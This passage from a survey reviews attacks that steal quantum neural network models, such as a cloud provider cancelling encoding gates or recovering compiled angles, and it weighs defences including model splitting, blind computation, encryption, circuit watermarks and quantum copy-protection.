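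Other evidence supports only part of the claim. *SoK*, the survey of attacks on quantum machine learning, found a quantum network more robust than a classical one when an attacker had changed some of the training labels. Training a copy on a victim's partly wrong answers is much the same situation. But the quantum network was substantially more vulnerable than the classical one to adversarial examples. Noise weakened one attack that corrupts training data but generally left a hidden backdoor working, and the survey calls noise an "unreliable passive defense".

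Deliberately adding noise may work better. *Evaluating Security Properties in the Execution of Quantum Circuits* (2025) cites work in which controlled crosstalk between qubits improved resistance to gradient-based attacks by up to 268%, but only in circuits that tolerate the extra noise.

### What a cloud provider can take

The owner of an ordinary network can use protected software environments to isolate it from the cloud provider's staff. Ghosh and Ghosh point out in *The Quantum Imitation Game* that this doesn't work for a QNN, because the quantum computer needs the full list of the network's gates to run it.

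That list mixes the trained gates with the gates that encode a customer's input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *QuMoS*, describe how a dishonest provider can separate them:

1. Pose as a customer and send the owner's service a known input.
2. Wait for the owner to send the finished circuit to the quantum computer, and save it.
3. Put the reverse of the encoding gates in front. If the encoding rotates a qubit by 0.7, for example, a rotation by −0.7 cancels it.

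What remains is the trained circuit, which the provider can run on new inputs. No training is necessary, and the result is exact.

The provider can use this circuit immediately, but only on the same kind of machine. To move it to other hardware or train it further, the provider would want the original gate angles, but these are obscured by compilation, which translates a circuit into the few gates a machine supports. On IBM's machines, for example, three rotations around different axes become three rotations around one axis, with new angles and two fixed gates in between.

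Ghosh and Ghosh recovered the angles by matching the pattern of gates against a table and then trying values until the compiled versions agreed. The average error was around 0.01. As a defence, they propose adding dummy gates, which are extra rotations with fixed angles. For a classifier with two qubits and three layers, adding two qubits and two layers made the search take about 1.76 times as long and reduced performance by less than 9%.

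This gain is small compared with the speedup from a better attack. In a follow-up, *AI-driven Reverse Engineering of QML Models*, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024) trained an ordinary neural network to turn compiled angles back into the original ones. It took around 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), including training, about a hundred times faster than the search. If dummy gates slowed this attack by the same factor, it would take half an hour. The average error rose to around 0.1, but a provider might be able to correct that by training the circuit a little more. Dummy gates also don't prevent the provider from running the stolen circuit with the dummies included.

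### Splitting the model among providers

In QuMoS, Wang and colleagues divide the model so that no provider ever has all of it. The model consists of up to seven small circuits arranged in a tree, and each runs at one of several providers. The measured results of one circuit become the input of the next. A search program, itself trained by reinforcement learning, tries 200 arrangements and looks for one that is accurate as a whole but useless in parts. It scores the protection as

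security = 1 − (accuracy of the best fragment at any one provider) / (accuracy of the whole model)

These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the most accurate arrangements that the program found:

| Task | Undivided model | Divided model | Best fragment | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 95.3 | 94.7 | 53.0 | 50 |
| Two kinds of clothing | 95.7 | 94.0 | 63.0 | 50 |
| Four digits | 75.7 | 76.3 | 28.7 | 25 |
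| Four kinds of clothing | 81.7 | 80.7 | 35.3 | 25 |

Splitting a model among providers is not enough to protect it. A random search for the arrangement that was most accurate on two digits produced a model with 94.7% accuracy, but one provider held a fragment that was 92.3% accurate by itself.

The security score also wrongly rewards fragments that do worse than guessing. In the best-scoring arrangement for two digits, no fragment was right more than 40.7% of the time. A provider who noticed this could swap the two labels and be right at least 59.3% of the time. For four kinds of clothing, the best-scoring arrangement had a fragment accuracy of 4.3%, which is far too low to be chance, so that fragment also contains information about the correct answer.

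Wang and colleagues tested the fragments as a provider would find them, without further training, but a provider could query the complete service as a customer and use the answers to train the missing parts, starting from the stolen fragment. The method also assumes that the providers don't cooperate. The researchers used IBM's simulators of three noisy machines instead of real providers, and reduced the images to 4 × 4 pixels.

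*A Survey on Security with Quantum Computing* (2026) describes related defences. In split compilation, the owner gives different parts of the circuit to different compilers so that no single compiler can reconstruct the design. In another proposal, the owner trains two QNNs in parallel with disguised outputs, then combines the outputs to get the real answer. These methods protect against providers and compilers, but a customer still receives the combined answer and can train a copy on it.

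### Hiding the computation from the provider

Blind quantum computation goes further by letting the provider run the whole computation without learning the input, the circuit or the result. In the standard version, the owner prepares single qubits, rotates each by a secret random angle, and sends them to the provider. The provider entangles them in a grid that is the same for every computation of that size, then measures them at angles the owner specifies.

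Suppose the computation needs a measurement at 90° and the qubit's secret angle is 135°. The owner asks for a measurement at 225°. The provider doesn't know the secret angle, so it learns nothing about the 90° from this number. The owner also randomly adds a half-turn to some of the angles, which reverses their results, so the provider can't interpret the results either. Later angles depend on earlier results, so the owner and provider have to exchange messages throughout the computation.

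The owner therefore needs equipment to prepare qubits and a connection to carry them, which is why Wang and colleagues rejected the method. The method also demands a lot of the quantum computer. *On the Computational Complexity of Blind Quantum Machine Learning* (Fleur, Propp and Feld, 2026) presents a minimal experiment in which a customer gets a recommendation for one of two options, each described by two bits. The experiment needs 12 qubits on the provider's machine, which reuses them, along with 750 remotely prepared qubit states, 750 measurements and 900 two-qubit gates.

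On the IBM machine that Fu and Chen attacked, two-qubit gates had an error rate of at least 0.46%. At that rate, a run with 900 such gates would avoid a two-qubit error only about 1.6% of the time. Averaging over 1,000 shots would take 750,000 freshly prepared qubit states. However, Fleur and colleagues proved that the extra work grows slowly enough to preserve large quantum speed-ups, so the method may become practical on much better hardware.

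*Private Delegated Quantum Computing for User-Level and Industry-Level Settings* (2024) proposes that the model's owner apply all the single-qubit gates, which contain the weights, while the provider applies only the two-qubit gates. The qubits travel between them in encrypted form. If the owner also trains the model this way, the provider may still learn something from repeated values, the number of training rounds and the layout of the circuit.

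Encryption can also protect the customer. *Reverse Delegated Training and Private Inference via Perfectly-Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (Ortega and Martin-Delgado, 2026) describes a scheme in which customers send encrypted data to a QNN that computes on it without decrypting it. The scheme also hides the owner's circuit from the customer, but only with a certain probability. Customers must be able to decrypt their answers for the service to be useful, so they can still collect them to train a copy.

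### Watermarks in circuits

The first watermarks for quantum circuits mark the circuit rather than its behaviour. In *Multi-Stage Watermarking for Quantum Circuits*, Yang, Guo and Jiang (2024) hide a signature in choices that the compiler makes, such as which physical qubits to use. Picking one of eight possible assignments encodes three symbols. The owner can also insert pairs of gates that cancel each other.

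A thief can erase much of this signature by compiling the circuit again. In *BVQC*, Chu, Jiang and Chen (2025) tested this on six circuits. Recompiling raised the average probability that an unmarked circuit would match the signature by chance from about 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 100. The watermark itself raised the circuits' average error on one IBM machine from 0.036 to 0.107.

Chu and colleagues therefore train the watermark into the gate angles. The owner chooses a secret starting state for the qubits, a secret way of measuring them, and a target value T. Training then minimises

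α · (loss on the real task) + β · (loss with the secret settings − T)²

where α and β set the balance between the two goals. Anyone who runs the circuit with the secret settings should get a loss close to T. Recompiling doesn't change this, because it preserves what the circuit computes. The secret settings have to interfere as little as possible with the real task. In one test without this precaution, the error rose from 0.013 to 0.263.

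The watermarking method assumes a thief who has the circuit and can't train a new one. That describes some dishonest providers, but not a customer who builds a copy from the model's answers. The customer's copy would probably not carry the watermark, because the customer never sees an answer produced with the secret settings.

Zhou and Wu (2025), in *Watermarking Quantum Neural Networks Based on Sample Grouped and Paired Training*, use trigger images instead, much like the backdoor watermarks for ordinary networks. They added a white block to some training images of one digit and labelled them as another. These are the results for a 16-qubit model, run in simulation, that distinguishes 8s from 9s:

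| Trigger images among 200 training images | Accuracy on normal images | Triggers with the planted label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 40% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 80% |
| 20 | 89% | 100% |

The owner can check this watermark through ordinary queries, but it is weaker evidence than the last column suggests, because all the triggers have the same block and the same planted label. A model that was not stolen but happened to classify a white block as a 9 would give the planted label for nearly all of them.

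Zhou and Wu didn't test whether the watermark survives in a copy trained on the model's answers, and there seems to be no such test for any quantum watermark. In ordinary networks, a backdoor watermark of this kind almost disappeared from copies. A QNN may behave differently if an attacker can solve for its whole output function. A copy made this way would agree with the victim on every input, including the triggers, so it would inherit any watermark that shows in the answers. But the equations for solving for that function don't apply directly to Zhou and Wu's model, because an ordinary network layer transforms the image before it reaches the circuit.

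Newer work protects other targets. *Q-Tag* (2026) watermarks models that generate quantum circuits. It criticises existing circuit watermarks for either giving no protection before deployment or adding redundant gates.

### Quantum copy-protection

The no-cloning theorem might protect a program that the owner hands over, although it doesn't protect a QNN that answers queries. In 2009, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed quantum copy-protection, in which a customer receives a program as a quantum state. The customer can run it on any input but can't turn it into two working programs. An ordinary computer file can't have this property, because anyone can copy its bits.

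Aaronson also pointed out that no design can copy-protect a function that a customer can efficiently learn from its inputs and outputs. The customer can run the protected program on enough inputs to work out the function, then write an ordinary program that computes it, without needing to copy the quantum state. Copy-protection therefore could not protect a QNN with one feature encoded once, which has three unknowns, or one with eight features in amplitude encoding, which has 36.

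Quantum copy-protection could help only with functions that are hard to learn from queries. Jerbi and colleagues constructed a model that returns 1 for a single secret pattern and 0 for everything else, which is the kind of function cryptographers have tried to protect. Aaronson showed that copy-protection is possible for all functions that can't be learned efficiently, provided that everyone has access to a certain idealised quantum operation. Without that operation, the guarantee doesn't hold in general. In 2020, Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions are hard to learn but still impossible to copy-protect.

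Customers would also need a quantum computer of their own that can store the program and run it repeatedly without destroying it.
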